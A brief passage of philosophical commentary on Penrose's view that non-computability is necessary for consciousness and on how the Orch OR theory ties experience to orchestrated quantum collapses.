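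Penrose can reply that he has claimed only that non-computability is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient. In his view, consciousness evolved because it lets animals make judgements that no algorithm could make. If he is right, a non-computable law would help explain what consciousness does.

Orch OR addresses the separate question of why there is any experience at all by assuming that each organised collapse is a moment of experience. This assumption does not depend on how the outcome of the collapse comes about, so someone who accepted it could also apply it to collapses with random outcomes.
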